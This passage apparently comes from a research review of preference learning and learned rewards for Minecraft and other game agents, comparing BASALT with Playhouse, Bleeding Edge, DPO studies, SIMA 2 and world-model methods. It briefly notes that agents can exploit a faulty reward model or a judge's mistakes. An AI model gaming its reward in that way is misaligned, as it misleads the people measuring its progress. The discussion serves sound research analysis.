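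The researchers explain that copying good attempts does not discourage common mistakes. That can explain why cloning helped so little, but not why it cut the success rate on obsidian by more than half, since an agent that copies its successes should normally succeed at least as often as before. Overfitting to a few hundred attempts may have contributed to the drop.

The results in the table also come from the three starting scenarios per task used for tuning. Further tests changed the landscape, tools or object positions. In these tests, GROOT mined obsidian in 8.2% of attempts after goal tuning, up from 4.2% before. Adjusting only the goal worked better than adjusting the whole policy in all six tasks where the two methods were compared in changed settings. Keeping the policy fixed also preserves what it learned by imitation.

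This evidence includes almost no BASALT-like tasks. Zhao and colleagues excluded building tasks because the game gives no reward for them. They used human labels in only one experiment, on climbing a hill, with 40 good and 40 bad attempts. In TrueSkill ratings based on human judgements, the tuned agent scored 26.0 and the original 24.8, each with an uncertainty of about 0.9. The difference of 1.2 is slightly smaller than its own uncertainty, so the experiment most like BASALT was inconclusive.

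### How the conditions compared with BASALT

The BASALT column below describes the 2022 edition. Its success rates for the cloned policy come from the later tests by Ryu and colleagues.

| | BASALT | Playhouse | Bleeding Edge | Preference Goal Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting policy** | Found caves in 27% of attempts, never completed the other tasks | Often followed instructions correctly | Reached a jump pad in 89% of attempts | GROOT sometimes completed every task |
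| **Labels** | At most 10 hours of human feedback for four tasks | 5.1 million human marks | 100 to 500,000 comparisons by a program | A few hundred attempts per task, ranked by game reward |
| **Cost of experience** | Four days on one machine for four tasks, with limits of 3 to 12 minutes per attempt | Many simulators in parallel | One day of play, with attempts of up to 10 seconds | A few hundred attempts per round |
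| **How the reward model started** | KAIROS built it on VPT | From the cloned agent | From the cloned agent, kept fixed | No reward model |
| **Automatic measure of success** | None | Six scripted tasks | Which pad the agent reached | Game reward |

These studies differ from BASALT in too many ways for the table to show which difference mattered most. Results within the studies are more informative, and they suggest most clearly that the starting policy mattered. In Bleeding Edge, the same method and an equally accurate reward model worked much less well from starting points where the agent rarely succeeded. In Minecraft, STEVE-1 gained nothing on the two tasks where it began with no successes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't work unless the original agent sometimes succeeds.

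A BASALT agent might have improved without completing a task, because people can reward partial success. Playhouse raters gave a positive mark when the agent picked up the right object, even if it hadn't yet put it in the right place. A judge could similarly favour an attempt in which the agent walked to a good ledge with its bucket. But this only works if the agent makes some partial progress and people notice it.

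The number of labels needed depends heavily on the task. Jelley and colleagues needed only to distinguish three outcomes, and their program never made a mistake. The Playhouse reward model had to judge thousands of instructions in ordinary language. A single BASALT task probably falls between these. Learning to recognise a waterfall might take a few hundred good comparisons, while learning to judge how beautiful it is could take many more.

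KAIROS also built its reward model on a pre-trained policy but only tied with the cloning baseline, so doing this was not enough by itself.

Bleeding Edge also shows that learning by practice can work in a slow game if the attempts are short. Its 9,600 attempts took about a day. The same number of five-minute waterfall attempts would take 33 days at normal speed.

The Playhouse agent probably needed much more experience. Each update used 96 sequences of 50 steps from new play. At that rate, 10,000 updates would use 48 million steps if the agent learned from each step only once. MineRL, at its fastest measured speed, could generate about that many in BASALT's entire four days.

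An automatic measure of success, which KAIROS lacked, may have helped more than the table suggests. It let Jelley and colleagues see that training for the right-hand pad was failing, and they traced the problem by checking where successful attempts had begun. It also let Abramson and colleagues compare two kinds of reward model.

The comparison is also biased in favour of the successful studies. Researchers usually publish a method after they have made it work, whereas a competition ranks whatever teams have ready by the deadline. KAIROS might have done better if it had had another year to adjust its method.

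The Playhouse results are the most encouraging for preference learning at a larger scale. Preference learning improved on cloning at every model size tested, from 5 million to 165 million parameters, and performance was still rising at the largest. But the experiments don't show how the gains depend on the amount of human feedback. Abramson and colleagues also point out that a reward model is useful only near the behaviour it was trained on, so the agent needs new labels as it improves. A larger network doesn't remove the need for people to keep labelling, although AI judges might.

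### When a learned reward can add anything

A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to train it, so it isn't obvious why using one should help when DPO can train a policy on the comparisons directly.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two approaches can produce the same policy. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible solution and that reward models and policies can represent the same set of preferences. It also assumes a known environment, as in text generation, where choosing a word only adds it to the text.

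In practice, the reward model helped when the researchers trained two language models to summarise text, using the same starting model, comparisons and training algorithm. One model learned directly from the existing comparisons. For the other, a reward model ranked 25 new summaries of each text, and the language model learned from the best and worst. A judge model preferred the second model's summaries to the reference summaries 10 to 12 percentage points more often than it preferred the first model's.

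Swamy and colleagues explain this by arguing that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. A reward model can therefore learn to recognise good summaries from fewer examples than a policy would need to learn to write them. Training then only has to search among policies that do well under a fairly simple reward, instead of every policy the network could represent.

They tested this by making writing and judging about equally hard. With two-word summaries, the advantage shrank to at most about one percentage point. It disappeared when they replaced the usual preferences with a score for matching the words of a particular human summary. To give that score, a judge has to know the human summary, and anyone who knows it could write it out.

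Other researchers have proposed instead that feedback on a model's own outputs is inherently more useful, that new samples make it easier to keep the policy close to its starting point, or that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar outputs. Swamy and colleagues found evidence that some of these are not the whole explanation, but they acknowledge that several factors could contribute.

Swamy and colleagues' experiments compare two ways of using preferences, so they don't directly show when preferences work better than imitation. But the same reasoning supports an old argument for learning a reward from demonstrations instead of copying them. In a maze, a few examples are enough to show that reaching the exit is good, but a policy has to learn the correct turn at every junction. Similarly, recognising a waterfall should be much easier than finding a ledge, pouring the water and climbing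 down to look at it. Swamy and colleagues expect the benefit to grow in tasks that require longer planning, which would make Minecraft a promising case.

However, a preference for simple rewards helps only if the simplest reward that fits the labels matches what people want. That probably wasn't true of NotYourRL's automatic labels.

The theory also leaves out a possible benefit of practice in games. A Minecraft agent can pour water over a particular ledge and learn something from the result that is in neither the demonstrations nor the comparisons. Practice could therefore add more in Minecraft than in text generation, but it also requires far more resources.

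### Why language models have it easier

A language model can produce outputs for people to compare without running a slow simulator. Swamy and colleagues could generate 25 summaries for every text in their dataset. Running a Minecraft agent through 25 full-length waterfall attempts, one after another at normal speed, would take more than two hours.

People can also read two short answers quickly, and both can respond to the same prompt. Abramson and colleagues give this as a reason comparisons work well for text but less well for long interactions, which diverge even from identical starting points.

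A pre-trained language model can usually write a passable summary before preference training begins, so most pairs contain a summary worth judging. Language models can still learn to exploit a faulty reward model, but researchers can generate and check new answers much faster than they can collect and watch new Minecraft attempts.

### Learned rewards in recent game agents

SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent built on the Gemini model, plays many 3D games using the screen, keyboard and mouse. It learned mainly from human play and then practised tasks whose success a program could check (SIMA Team, 2025, *SIMA 2*). This main stage of practice therefore didn't use a learned reward. The published game scores compare the finished agent with its predecessor and with people, so they don't show how much the practice improved on imitation alone.

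The team did use a learned judge in a separate experiment with ASKA, a Viking survival game that was not in the agent's training data. Gemini watched each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100. The researchers had adjusted its written scoring instructions to agree with people's preferences on a small set of paired attempts. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts. It first reached the success threshold of 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and eventually on all of them. Its average score also passed that of experienced human players.

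Gemini supplied both the training scores and the final scores, so some of this improvement could come from the agent exploiting Gemini's mistakes. In a more convincing test, the team trained an agent on tasks that Gemini had also invented, then had people guide it through the game's early stages. It built a shelter within an hour, progressing much further than the original SIMA 2.

Unlike BASALT, the ASKA experiment used human comparisons to adjust a judge that could already interpret video, so a small set was enough. A BASALT team with access to such a judge could spend its ten hours checking and correcting it, instead of training a new network to recognise a waterfall. Minecraft tests of AI judges suggest that this would work better for checking progress than for judging creativity.

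In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) instead make experience easier to collect. They train a network on recordings of a car-racing game to predict what will happen after each action. A person drives for a few minutes in this simulator, then compares pairs of clips and explains each choice, for example by saying that one car drove onto the grass. The reward model learns from these answers, and the agent plans its actions using the reward model and the simulator.

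In tests with real users, preferences led to substantially better driving than other kinds of feedback. Having a person drive also produced useful clips with much less computation than other methods. A person could similarly help a Minecraft agent that never pours water by showing the reward model good and bad waterfalls before the agent has made any. Dreamer 4 shows that a learned simulator of Minecraft is possible.
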